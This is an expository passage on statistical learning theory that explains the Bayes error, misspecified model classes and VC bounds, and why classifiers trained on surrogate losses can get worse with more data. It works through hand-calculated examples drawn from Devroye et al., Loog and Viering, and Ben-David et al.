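# When more training data raises the error rate, and why convergence to the Bayes error can be arbitrarily slow

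## What are the error rate, the Bayes error and a misspecified model?

In statistics and machine learning, a classifier sorts objects into categories based on past examples. Spam filters and programs that read handwritten digits are classifiers. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of such methods, began in Russia in the 1960s. One of its main subjects is how a classifier's accuracy depends on the number of examples it learns from. More examples often improve accuracy, but for some methods the error rises as the data grow. Other methods are guaranteed to converge to the lowest possible error, but no single rate of convergence holds for every problem. Stating either fact precisely requires a few definitions.

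### Examples and the error rate

With two categories, each example is a pair (X, Y), where X is the input, a number or a list of numbers, and Y is the label, 0 or 1. A probability distribution, unknown to whoever builds the classifier, determines how often each pair occurs. The training set consists of n independent draws from it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain that digits from many different writers are close to an independent sample of all handwritten digits, but that independence fails for chemical compounds with known medical uses, because chemists choose which compounds to test. The standard theory also assumes that the distribution stays the same over time. So stale or unrepresentative examples are not the cause when error rises with more data in this setting.

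A classifier g is a function that turns each X into a 0 or a 1. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution:

L(g) = P(g(X) ≠ Y).

The error rate is also called the risk under zero-one loss, because it is the average penalty when each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. A learning rule takes a training set of any size and returns a classifier. L_n is the error rate of the classifier it returns for a particular training set of size n. L_n is random, because a different draw of examples would give a different classifier. Its average over all possible training sets of size n is the expected error, E L_n.

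Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, prefer L_n to its average over training sets, because a practitioner has only the data at hand. The average is the better guide to whether more data help, since an unlucky draw can make any single training set worse. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, accordingly reserve the term "learning curve" for the plot of expected performance against n. A learner is monotone if its expected error never rises when the training set gains one more example.

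### The Bayes error

Suppose a mail filter uses only the number of links in a message, which ranges from one to four, to predict whether it is spam. Y = 1 means the message is spam, and η(x) is the share of spam among messages with x links. Most three-link messages in this example are newsletters that the inbox's owner wants.

| Links x | Share of all mail | η(x) | Best label | Unavoidable error |
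|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

At each x the filter has two options. Labelling the message 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and labelling it 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The better option is 1 when η(x) exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. The classifier that does this everywhere is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error:

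L* = E min(η(X), 1 − η(X)).

Here L* = 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.17. No filter that uses only the number of links can have a lower error rate, no matter how much mail it is trained on.

The Bayes error, L*, depends on the distribution and the choice of features, not on the learning method, so better features can lower it but more examples can't. Devroye and colleagues give the example of a student who passes a course if the sum of hours of television, daily beers, and an unobservable remainder that covers things like laziness stays below 7. All three quantities are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The Bayes error is about 0.0200 when television and beer are both known, and 0.0224 when only television is known. With no information at all, it is 0.0296, the share of students who fail.

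If we knew η, we could write down the Bayes classifier directly. In practice η is unknown, so a learning rule can use only the training set.

### Model classes and misspecification

Every learning rule returns classifiers from a fixed collection, its model class. A designer might decide that the mail filter should flag a message when its number of links is at least some threshold t. Different values of t give five distinct filters on this inbox.

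| Filter | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.57 |
| Flag two links or more | 0.25 |
| Flag three links or more | 0.43 |
| Flag four links | 0.35 |
| Flag nothing | 0.43 |

The best threshold has an error rate of 0.25, well above the Bayes error of 0.17. The Bayes classifier labels the four kinds of message 0, 1, 0, 1, and no threshold can produce those labels. The model class is therefore misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the best possible classifier. For methods that model probabilities, a class is also called misspecified if it leaves out the true distribution. Misspecification is easy to overlook because a class can contain the best classifier for one problem but not for a similar one. In the student example, a straight line is the right boundary between passing and failing. Devroye and colleagues point out that if the number of beers were squared in the sum, even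 the best linear classifier would be worse than the Bayes classifier, however much data there was.

Whatever classifier a rule returns, the excess of its error rate over L* splits into two parts:

L_n − L* = (L_n − best in class) + (best in class − L*).

The first bracket is the estimation error, the price of having to pick from the class on the evidence of a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, the price of the class itself. Suppose an unrepresentative batch of mail leads the designer to the filter that flags only four-link messages. Its error rate is 0.35, which breaks down as

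0.35 = 0.17 (Bayes error) + 0.08 (approximation error) + 0.10 (estimation error).

More mail can remove the 0.10 but not the 0.08. To remove the 0.08, the designer needs a larger class, such as all sixteen ways of labelling the four link counts, but a larger class usually increases the estimation error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe the size of the class as the way to balance the two errors.

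### Choosing from the class

The most direct way to choose a member of the class is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which selects the one with the lowest average loss on the training set. Under zero-one loss, this is the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Finding it can be very hard. The number of mistakes changes in jumps as the decision boundary moves, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and an algorithm can't use it to decide which way to move the boundary. For linear classifiers with many features, the exact problem is NP-hard, and no efficient general algorithm for it is known.

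Most practical methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the error rate. The oldest is squared loss. A spam filter that uses it scores spam as +1 and legitimate mail as −1, fits the straight line with the smallest average squared distance from those scores, and flags any message for which the line is above zero. Other methods use the hinge loss (as in support vector machines) or the logistic loss.

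In the example inbox, minimizing squared loss instead of the error rate produces a poor filter. With unlimited data, the best-fitting line is 0.4x − 0.94, which crosses zero at 2.35 links. The resulting filter flags messages with three links or more and has an error rate of 0.43, the same as a filter that flags nothing. The three-link newsletters flatten the line, and its value at two links is −0.14, slightly below zero when it should be above. The class contains a better threshold, with an error rate of 0.25, but minimizing squared loss does not select it.

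Devroye and colleagues state that, even with a single feature, the gap in error rate between the least-squares classifier and the best linear one can come arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose 49% of examples are at x = 1 with label 1, 49% at x = −1 with label 0, 1% at x = −100 with label 1, and 1% at x = 100 with label 0. Predicting 1 for positive x gives an error rate of 0.02. But the two distant points affect the squared loss so much that the fitted line slopes downwards, and the classifier gets 98% of examples wrong. This could not happen in the limit of unlimited training data if the class contained the Bayes classifier's labelling of all four points and training minimised zero-one loss.

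### The classical bound on estimation error

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a guarantee for ERM applied to the error rate itself. The argument starts with a single classifier, chosen without looking at the data. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from the true error rate by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

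ERM, however, picks its classifier after seeing the training data, so a low training error may not mean a low error rate. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of X spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 exactly when X is at least 0.5. A classifier that memorises the training labels and outputs 1 everywhere else makes no training mistakes, so ERM over the class of all functions can choose it. Its error rate is one half at every n, the same as guessing.

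The remedy is to bound the gap between training error and true error rate for every classifier in the class at once. Let Δ be the largest such gap. The training error of the classifier that ERM selects is at most Δ below its true error rate, and that of the best classifier in the class is at most Δ above its true error rate. Since ERM minimizes training error, the estimation error is at most 2Δ. If the class has only m members, summing their separate probabilities shows that Δ reaches ε with probability at most 2m exp(−2nε²), which falls exponentially as n grows.

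For an infinite class, the count m must be replaced by a finite number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size n. Two classifiers that assign the same labels to all 2n points count as one. There are at most 2^(2n) such labelings, and many classes can produce far fewer.

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Thresholds of the form "flag at t or above" have VC dimension 1: they can label a single point either way, but of two points they can never flag the lower and pass the upper. On n distinct points they produce n + 1 patterns instead of 2^n. The class of all labellings of the four link counts has VC dimension 4. Whenever V is finite, the number of patterns grows only polynomially in n, and the exponential factor wins. For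 V above 2, Devroye and colleagues obtain

E L_n − best in class ≤ 16 √((V log n + 4) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds for every n and every distribution. A finer argument removes the logarithm, so that the estimation error shrinks at order n^(−1/2), uniformly over all distributions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf add the converse: ERM is sure to approach the best in its class, whatever the distribution, only if the VC dimension is finite.

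The worst-case expected estimation error cannot shrink faster than order n^(−1/2). Devroye and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing a classifier from a class with V of at least 2, and for any large enough n, there is a distribution for which the expected estimation error is at least a constant times √(L(V − 1)/n). Here L is the best error rate in the class, held fixed above zero. This distribution may differ for each n.

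### A bound and the curve beneath it

For thresholds, the version of the bound that counts patterns directly is 1.13 at a thousand examples, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.40 at ten thousand examples and 0.047 at a million. On the example inbox, applying Hoeffding's inequality separately to each of the four inferior thresholds shows that the expected estimation error of ERM is already below 0.001 with a thousand messages. The bound is so much larger because it must also cover inboxes where two thresholds have nearly equal error rates, and telling those thresholds apart takes many messages.

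So the bound is only an upper limit, and the expected error could rise even as the bound falls. With a best-in-class error of 0.25, the bound allows an expected error of up to 0.65 at ten thousand examples and up to 0.297 at a million. An error that rose from 0.251 at the first size to 0.280 at the second would stay within both limits. For ERM on the error rate, such a rise could not last, because the bound converges to 0.25. The bound does not apply to a learner that minimises a surrogate, so it does not rule out a lasting rise for that learner.

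The two are easy to confuse. Loog and Viering collect published statements that assume the learning curve falls. One is that the curve must start to decrease once the training set is larger than the VC dimension, which the bound does not imply.

The VC bound also measures distance only to the best classifier in the class, whose error can be far above L* if the class is misspecified. Some methods avoid this limit by letting the class grow with the data. Their expected error tends to L* for every distribution, a property called universal consistency. The VC bound for a fixed class does not give the rate of this convergence. This leaves two questions. Can a learner's expected error rise as its training set grows, and if so, can it stay higher? When the error is certain to converge to L*, how fast must it converge?

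## How can more data make a misspecified classifier worse?

A learner that minimises a surrogate loss can reach its lowest expected error at a finite number of examples, then get worse as the training set grows, and stay worse however much data it receives. Loog and Duin (2012), in *The Dipping Phenomenon*, named this behaviour dipping, after the shape of the learning curve. It differs from peaking, in which the rise in error goes away once the training set is large enough.

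### A worked example

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. Half of all examples belong to class A and lie at x = 0. The other half belong to class B, with 90% of them at x = 1 and 10% at x = −20. Class A could be healthy motors and class B faulty ones, with x as a vibration reading. A fault usually raises the reading slightly, but one fault in ten also damages the sensor, which then gives a reading far below zero.

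The learner averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. Its decision boundary is therefore a single threshold halfway between the two averages, and every point on B's side gets the label B.

The Bayes error is 0, because no value of x occurs with both labels. No single threshold achieves that, since B lies on both sides of A. The best threshold lies between 0 and 1 and labels points to its right as B. It misclassifies only the far B examples, for an error rate of 5%. The next best lies between −20 and 0 and labels points to its left as B. It misclassifies only the near B examples, for an error rate of 45%.

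The average of the B examples determines which of these two the learner returns. If j of the k training examples from B are far ones, their average is

1 − 21j/k,

because moving one example from 1 to −20 lowers the total by 21. When the average is positive, the learner returns the 5% threshold, and when it is negative, the 45% threshold. The average turns negative as soon as far examples make up more than 1/21 of the B sample, or about 4.8%. Their true share is 10%, and the true average of B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. With enough data the boundary therefore settles at −0.55 and the error rate at 45%.

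Small training sets often lead to a different boundary. Suppose the learner has k examples of each class, with k at most 20. A single far example is then at least 1/20 of the B sample, which is enough to make the average negative. So the learner returns the good threshold only if its training set has no far example at all, which happens with probability 0.9^k. The expected error is

0.05 × 0.9^k + 0.45 × (1 − 0.9^k) = 0.45 − 0.40 × 0.9^k.

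| Examples per class, k | Chance of the good threshold | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 31.1% |
| 20 | 0.122 | 40.1% |
| 22 | 0.339 | 31.4% |
| 41 | 0.074 | 42.0% |
| 100 | 0.024 | 44.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 45.0% |

The learner does best with one example of each class. Nine times in ten, its only B example lies at 1, and leaving out the far group leads to a better threshold. In a larger sample, the average of the B examples tends to be closer to the true average of class B, which includes the far group and puts the threshold in the wrong place.

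The error drops just past k = 21 because the number of far examples must be a whole number. At k = 21, one far example brings the B average to exactly 0, level with A, and the learner can only guess. From k = 22 to k = 41, it takes two far examples to make the average negative. The error drops again past k = 42, to 37.7% at k = 43, and past k = 63, but each drop is smaller than the last and the error never returns to 9%.

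On this problem, the nearest-average rule is identical to the least-squares classifier. With a single feature, equally many examples of each class and B scored as +1, the fitted line always crosses zero halfway between the two class averages and slopes up towards the B average, so its predictions match those in the table. Regularisation does not help, because a penalty on the slope flattens the line without moving the point where it crosses zero.

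### The two conditions

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, trace dipping to the combination of a misspecified model class and a learner that optimises something other than the measure plotted on the learning curve. The motor example meets both conditions. No threshold can represent the true boundary, and the learner uses averages, in which one example at −20 cancels out twenty at 1. The far group is only a tenth of class B, but it contributes −2 to the class average, while the near group contributes 0.9.

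Changing the objective is enough to prevent the dip. Suppose the learner still uses a single threshold but picks the one with the fewest training mistakes, as in ERM. The good threshold makes one mistake for each far example in the training set, and the bad one makes one for each near example. ERM therefore chooses the good threshold unless at least half of the B examples are far, which almost never happens with ten examples per class.

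Enlarging the class of classifiers also stops more data from raising the error. Suppose the learner still compares distances to averages but can use two averages for class B, chosen to minimize the total squared distance from each B example to the nearer average. Once the training set contains both kinds of B example, the two averages sit at 1 and −20, and the classifier makes no mistakes. Its expected error is 0.05 × 0.9^k + 0.45 × 0.1^k, where the first term covers training sets with only near B examples and the second covers those with only far ones.

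| Examples per class | One average per class | Threshold with fewest mistakes | Two averages for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 31.1% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 40.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 45.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The three learners are equally good with one example per class. What separates them is what they do with more.

The two columns on the right follow from a general argument. A dip requires the expected error at some finite n to be lower than its limit. If a learner minimises training mistakes over a class of finite VC dimension, its error converges to that of the best classifier in the class, and it cannot return a classifier with a lower error at any n. If a learner's error converges to the Bayes error, no classifier has an error below the limit. Viering and Loog (2021) likewise conclude in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that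 a consistent learner's error cannot dip in this way. Loog and colleagues show that the error can still rise temporarily, even when a learner minimises the loss used to evaluate it.

The two conditions make a dip possible but not certain. If the far group in the motor example moves from −20 to −5 and nothing else changes, the class is still misspecified and the learner still works with averages, but the true average of B is now 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is on the correct side of A. The expected error then tends to 5%, the best a threshold can achieve, but it rises first. With up to five examples per class, a single far example is still enough to turn the average negative, so the error climbs from 9.0% to 21.4% as before. It later falls, reaching 5.8% at a hundred examples per class.

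The two learning curves are the same up to k = 5. Someone with only those five points would need more data, or some knowledge of how far out the rare examples lie, to tell whether the rise would last.

Some reported cases fit the two conditions less neatly. Viering and Loog describe an experiment in which Frey and Fisher trained the decision-tree program C4.5 on synthetic data with yes-or-no features, where the label depended on whether the number of "yes" features was odd or even. The test error rose with the number of examples. A large enough tree can represent this rule exactly, so the class of trees is not the obstacle. Frey and Fisher attributed the rise to the program's greedy search, which chooses one split at a time, because no single split is informative for this problem. Viering and Loog consider this close to a mismatched objective, which seems fair, though it stretches the term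 "misspecified class" to cover cases where the class contains the right classifier but the search does not find it.

Meng and Xie constructed a time series for which a least-squares fit can get worse as data is added, even though the model is adequate. The noise distribution changes at every time step, so the examples do not all come from one distribution. Fitting the model by likelihood instead of least squares removes the problem.

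### Loog and Duin's problem and a lemma on maximum likelihood

Loog and Duin's example has one feature and two classes, and many well-known linear classifiers dip on it. Viering and Loog plot a version that differs slightly from the original, according to their code page, *ill behaved learning curves*. They list the support vector machine, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and the least-squares classifier as methods that dip. A small training set can produce the linear classifier with the lowest possible error rate. With unlimited data, the boundary ends up near x = 0, where the error rate is higher.

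The methods on that list have little in common beyond a linear boundary and a surrogate loss. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a bell curve, logistic regression models the probability of the label, and the support vector machine does neither, so the dip does not depend on a peculiarity of squared loss. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) later used the same problem to test procedures that replace an old classifier only if the new one does better on held-out examples. They ran a least-squares classifier for 150 rounds, with 50 new examples in each.

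An older example, from 1996, is simpler still. Devroye and colleagues consider maximum likelihood, the method that selects the model under which the observed labels are most probable. Their class has only two models, and both ignore the input. One puts the probability of label 1 at 0.45 everywhere, so its classifier always answers 0. The other puts it at 0.95, so its classifier always answers 1. The data come from this distribution:

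| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| X = 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Label 1 has a total probability of 5/9. Always answering 1 is therefore wrong 4/9 of the time and always answering 0 is wrong 5/9 of the time, so the 0.95 model gives the better classifier. (The Bayes error is 1/3, but reaching it requires looking at X.)

Maximum likelihood settles on the other one. The average log-likelihood per example tends to

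(5/9) log 0.45 + (4/9) log 0.55 = −0.709

for the 0.45 model, and to

(5/9) log 0.95 + (4/9) log 0.05 = −1.360

for the 0.95 model. As a description of a label that is 1 about 56% of the time, 0.45 is much closer than 0.95. It is on the wrong side of one half, but the likelihood takes no account of which side a model is on. With probability one, the method picks the 0.45 model for all sufficiently large n, and its error rate converges to that of the worse of the two classifiers.

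A short calculation confirms that the learning curve for this problem dips. Maximum likelihood selects the 0.95 model only when more than about 76% of the training labels are 1. With one example, this happens whenever the label is 1, which has probability 5/9, so the expected error is 40/81, or 49.4%. With two examples, both labels must be 1, and the expected error is 52.1%. In the limit, the error is 55.6%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

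Loog and Viering point out that the only thing to learn here is how common each label is. The example therefore doesn't need outliers, far-away points or geometry. It works because the model class omits the true distribution and closeness in likelihood is different from closeness in error rate.

Devroye and colleagues also prove that if the class has finitely many models and one of them gives the correct probability of label 1 at every x, the error rate of the maximum likelihood choice converges to the Bayes error. This is because the correct model has the highest expected log-likelihood, and any model that leads to a worse classifier falls short of it by some fixed amount. By the law of large numbers, maximum likelihood therefore becomes increasingly unlikely to choose a worse model as the data grow. In the example above, adding a third model with probability 1/3 at X = 0 and 2/3 at X =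 1 would lower the limiting error rate from 5/9 to 1/3.

A more practical hazard also arises when the two models put the probability of label 1 at 0 and at 1, and the true probability is 1/3. Once the training set contains both labels, each model assigns the data a probability of zero, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the model with fewer training mistakes would soon favour the one that always answers 0.

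### Convex losses with an error rate near 1

The limiting error can be much worse than in the examples so far. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) prove in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that, for every convex surrogate, it can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when some linear classifier makes hardly any mistakes. The graph of a convex loss curves upwards or is straight, so an algorithm moving downhill can't get stuck before reaching the minimum. Squared, hinge and logistic loss are all convex.

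The labels are Y = +1 and Y = −1. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = wx + b and predicts its sign, so the product Y f(X) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A surrogate loss has the form φ(Y f(X)), where φ(z) is max(0, 1 − z) for the hinge loss, log(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic loss, and (1 − z)² for squared loss.

The construction uses two small numbers, ν and M, and four points.

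| x | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | ν/2 |
| −M | −1 | (1 − ν)/2 |
| M | +1 | (1 − ν)/2 |
| 1 | −1 | ν/2 |

The classifier that predicts +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left gets every point near zero right and both distant points wrong, so its error rate is ν.

Now consider what minimising the surrogate does. The table looks the same if we reverse both the sign of x and the labels. Because of this symmetry and the convexity of φ, some line through the origin is among the minimisers, so we can set b = 0 and look only at the slope w. The average loss is

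R(w) = (1 − ν) φ(Mw) + ν φ(−w).

At w = 0 the line is flat and every score is 0. The slope of R at that point is

R′(0) = φ′(0) × [(1 − ν)M − ν].

For all the usual losses φ′(0) is negative, since a slightly positive product should have a lower loss than a slightly negative one. The bracket is also negative if M is smaller than ν/(1 − ν). R′(0) is then positive, so tilting the line slightly the right way increases the average loss and tilting it slightly the wrong way reduces it. Since R is convex, its minimum is at a negative w. A line with negative slope misclassifies every point near zero, and its error rate is 1 − ν.

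With ν = 0.02 and M = 0.01, the error rate is 98%. Stretching the x-axis by a factor of 100 turns this distribution into the four-point distribution on which least squares misclassifies 98% of examples. The derivation extends that result from squared loss to the hinge loss, the logistic loss and any other convex loss with a negative slope at zero. Shrinking ν further, and M along with it, brings the error rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

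The calculation does not depend on the exact shape of φ. Near the flat line, only the average of XY matters, and it weights each example in proportion to its distance from zero. In the motor example, with B as +1, this average is ½ × (−1.1) = −0.55. In the limit, every such loss therefore gives a line that slopes downwards and has an error rate of at least 45%, so changing from least squares to logistic regression would not have helped.

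Ben-David and colleagues study the limiting classifier, but small samples again give a lower error. If ν = 0.02 and M = 0.01, a training set of ten examples contains neither of the distant points with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. In that case, unless all ten labels are the same, which is very unlikely, the remaining points are perfectly separable and minimising the surrogate finds the right direction. The expected error at n = 10 is therefore at most about 20%, compared with 98% in the limit.

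### How a margin limits the damage

In the construction, the good classifier gets 98% of examples right, but these examples, at M and −M, lie much closer to its boundary than the ones it gets wrong. Ben-David and colleagues show that the damage is limited if the examples the good classifier gets right lie well away from its boundary.

They scale the inputs so that no point is further than 1 from the origin and suppose that some linear classifier gets all but a share ν of the examples right by a margin of at least M. Write B = 1/M. A linear score with slope at most B then exists for which Y f(X) is at least 1 except on that share ν. For the hinge loss, the resulting guarantee follows in a few steps:

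1. Where Y f(X) is at least 1, the hinge loss is 0.
2. On the exceptions the score is no lower than −B in the wrong direction, so the hinge loss is at most B + 1.
3. The good classifier's average hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν, and the minimiser's can't be higher.
4. Every mistake costs at least 1 in hinge loss, so the minimiser's error rate is at most (B + 1)ν as well.

With a margin of M = 0.1 and a share ν = 1% of exceptions, the error rate is at most 11%. With M = 0.01 and ν = 2%, the formula gives a bound of 2.02, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at ν = M/(M + 1), where the slope R′(0) also changes sign. Above that value of ν, no convex loss offers any guarantee. The harm that badly placed examples can do therefore depends on how their share compares with the margin, and even 2% can be far too many when the margin is small.

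The hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible convex loss, because Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every convex loss there is a distribution on which the minimiser's error rate is at least (B + 1)ν/2, or one half if that is smaller.

The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss when B is large, because both grow linearly for badly misclassified points. Many other losses are considerably worse. The worst-case error grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)², and exponentially with B for the exponential loss, e^(−z). If one example in 100,000 violates the margin and B is 2,000, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of about 2% or less, while for the squared hinge loss some distribution gives an error rate of at least 12.5%. These are worst cases, so the hinge loss won't necessarily do better on a particular dataset.

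People accept the mismatch because minimizing the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard, and allowing for a margin does not remove the difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no algorithm restricted to linear classifiers can compete with the best margin error in time polynomial in both 1/M and the desired accuracy. They also cite a method by Long and Servedio that may return a non-linear classifier and modestly improves the guarantee, from order ν/M to order ν/(M log(1/M)).

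### Classification calibration and why it needs a rich class

These results seem to conflict with a well-known theorem in favour of surrogates, which Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe published in 2006. Ben-David and colleagues discuss its scope. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if any function with the lowest average surrogate loss of all possible functions also has the Bayes error. By this theorem, a convex loss φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative.

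Squared, hinge, logistic and exponential loss all pass this test. The loss max(0, −z), which penalises only scores on the wrong side of zero, fails because its graph has a corner at zero. A function that gives every input the score 0 has no loss under max(0, −z), so it minimises the loss without separating the classes.

To see why the condition on the derivative is the right one, fix an input x and let η(x) be the probability that its label is +1. If the learner gives x the score s, the expected loss there is

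η(x) φ(s) + (1 − η(x)) φ(−s),

and its slope at s = 0 is (2η(x) − 1) φ′(0). Suppose η(x) is above one half, so that +1 is the best label. With φ′(0) negative, the slope is negative, and moving the score up from zero reduces the loss. By convexity the best score is positive, and its sign is the right prediction. When η(x) is below one half, everything is reversed and the best score is negative.

This argument sets the score separately at each x, which is possible in a rich class but not in a linear one, where changing the score at one point determines the change at every other point. In the four-point construction, an upward slope would reduce the loss at each point near zero, while a downward slope would reduce it at each distant point. All four points share a single w, and the distant points determine its sign because a given change in w moves their scores a hundred times as much. The same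 losses that are calibrated over all functions can therefore still lead to an error near 1 over lines.

In the motor example, expanding the model class slightly, from lines to quadratics, is enough to fix the problem. The quadratic 0.1x² + 1.9x − 1 equals −1 at x = 0 and +1 at both x = 1 and x = −20, so its squared loss and error rate are both zero. Squared loss is still a mismatched objective, but the mismatch no longer matters because the same function minimizes both squared loss and error rate.

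When training minimizes a surrogate loss such as squared error, the learned classifier can be poor even if the class contains the best one. Suppose 45% of examples are at x = 0 and always belong to A, 45% are at x = 1 and always belong to B, and the remaining 10% are at x = −20, where the label is B 49% of the time. The best label at −20 is A, so a threshold between 0 and 1 is the Bayes classifier, with an error rate of 4.9%. The class of lines contains this classifier, but least squares fits a line that crosses zero at −1.39, which puts every example at x = 0 in class B and gives an error rate of 49.9%.

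This happens because squared loss is lowest when the scores are −1 at 0, +1 at 1 and −0.02 at −20, and no line passes through those three points. The class must contain the function that minimises the surrogate loss over all functions, which is a stronger requirement than containing the right boundary. Some losses, such as hinge loss, are an exception when a linear classifier makes no mistakes. Minimising hinge loss over linear functions then also leads to zero error, because multiplying that classifier's scores by a large enough number brings its average hinge loss as close to 0 as one likes, whereas every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1. Squared loss lacks this guarantee because it also penalises scores that are on the right side but larger than 1 in magnitude. Suppose half of all examples belong to A and lie at 0, and the other half belong to B, with 90% of these at 1 and 10% at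 100. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes no mistakes, but least squares puts the boundary at 5.45 and gets 45% of examples wrong.

Nobody knows in advance whether a class contains the ideal function, which is a reason to choose a very large one. But calibration describes the function that minimises the true average loss, while a learner minimises the average loss over its training set. If the class is too large, the two functions can be very different. Devroye and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The class consists of all convex regions that contain the centre, and each model gives label 1 to the points inside its region. Maximum likelihood can choose a polygon whose corners are exactly the training points with label 1. This polygon fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies essentially every new point with that label, even though the Bayes error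 is 0.

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict when this happens. Devroye and colleagues also consider models in which the probability of label 1 is sin²(θx), with a single unknown θ. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a large enough θ makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any set of labels as closely as one likes. Maximum likelihood fails here even when the true θ is in the class, but it succeeds for the class of all decreasing functions on the same interval, which no finite number of parameters can describe.

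The usual solution is to let the class grow with the data, slowly enough that the training average remains reliable. Calibration then applies in the limit, and the error rate tends to the Bayes error. Ben-David and colleagues object that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, such an analysis typically establishes only what happens in the limit, not how many examples the learner needs before its error is close to that limit.

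## Can the error rise when the learner minimises the loss it is judged by?

A learner that minimises the error rate itself over a class of finite VC dimension cannot dip, but its error can still rise temporarily as training data is added.

The error can rise even when the learner chooses between two classifiers, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. Suppose 60% of labels are 1, and the learner picks the classifier with fewer training mistakes, or the one that answers 0 if they tie. Its expected error is 48.0% with one example, 52.8% with two and 47.0% with three. With two examples, the classifiers tie 48% of the time, and the learner then picks the worse one. If it broke ties with a coin toss, its expected error with two examples would be 48.0%, and the rise would disappear. Loog and colleagues found rises in standard methods, including least squares, that do not come from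 ties.

### Degrees of monotonicity

They distinguish four properties, according to where the expected loss must not rise when the training set grows from n to n + 1.

| Property | Distributions | Sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Local, for one distribution | A given one | A given n |
| Local, on a domain | All on that domain | A given n |
| Weak | All on that domain | Every n from some N onwards |
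| Global | All on that domain | Every n |

A learner is weakly monotone if there is a sample size N beyond which its expected loss never rises, whatever the distribution. Such a learner can still show peaking, as long as the peak comes before N. Loog and colleagues prove that linear models without an intercept are not even weakly monotone if they minimise squared, absolute or hinge loss and the inputs can lie arbitrarily close to zero. For any N, some distribution makes the expected loss rise at a sample size beyond N.

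### Why a rare example can do more harm in a larger sample

The proof uses distributions with only two points, one common and one very rare. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, βx, by least squares. Every example has y = 1. Almost all are at x = 0.1, and the rest, a share q = 0.00001, are at x = 1. A slope of 10 fits the common point exactly and a slope of 1 fits the rare one, but no slope fits both.

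For moderate n, the expected loss has two main parts:

1. The training set usually contains no rare example. The slope is then 10, and the loss is 81 on the rare point and 0 on the common one. Since a test example is rare with probability q, this part is about 81q.
2. With probability of about nq, the training set contains one rare example. It pulls the slope below 10, and the loss on the common point becomes 0.81/(0.99 + 0.01n)². Almost every test example pays this loss.

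To first order in q, the expected loss is therefore

q × (81 + 0.81n / (0.99 + 0.01n)²).

| Training examples | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8q |
| 10 | 87.8q |
| 99 | 101.5q |
| 1,000 | 87.7q |

As n grows, the chance of drawing the rare example grows in proportion. The harm from that example shrinks, because the additional common examples pull the slope back towards 10, but up to n = 99 the harm shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The expected loss therefore rises by 24% before it falls, and it returns to its starting level at about 9,000 examples.

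A lemma by Loog and colleagues turns this into a general test. Let D(n) be the loss on the common point after training on one rare example and n − 1 common ones. If training on common examples alone gives no loss on the common point, the expected loss rises from n to n + 1 for some small enough q whenever

(n + 1) D(n + 1) > n D(n).

The position of the common point determines where the rise ends. If the common point is at x = c instead of 0.1, the same calculation puts the peak at n = 1/c² − 1, which is 99 for c = 0.1, 9,999 for c = 0.01 and 999,999 for c = 0.001. The closer the common point is to zero, the less each common example influences the slope, so it takes more of them to outweigh a rare one. For any small c, the peak is about a quarter above the starting level, provided that q is much smaller than 1/n.

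So no sample size is large enough to rule out a later rise in expected loss for every distribution, although the loss eventually falls for each of these distributions. The increases are also small. With q = 0.00001, the expected loss rises from 0.00082 to 0.00101, whereas predicting 0 everywhere would give a loss of 1.

The squared loss rises here, but the error rate does not. If y = 1 is a class label, every slope between 1 and 10 gives both points the right sign, so the error rate is zero at every n.

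### Is misspecification to blame?

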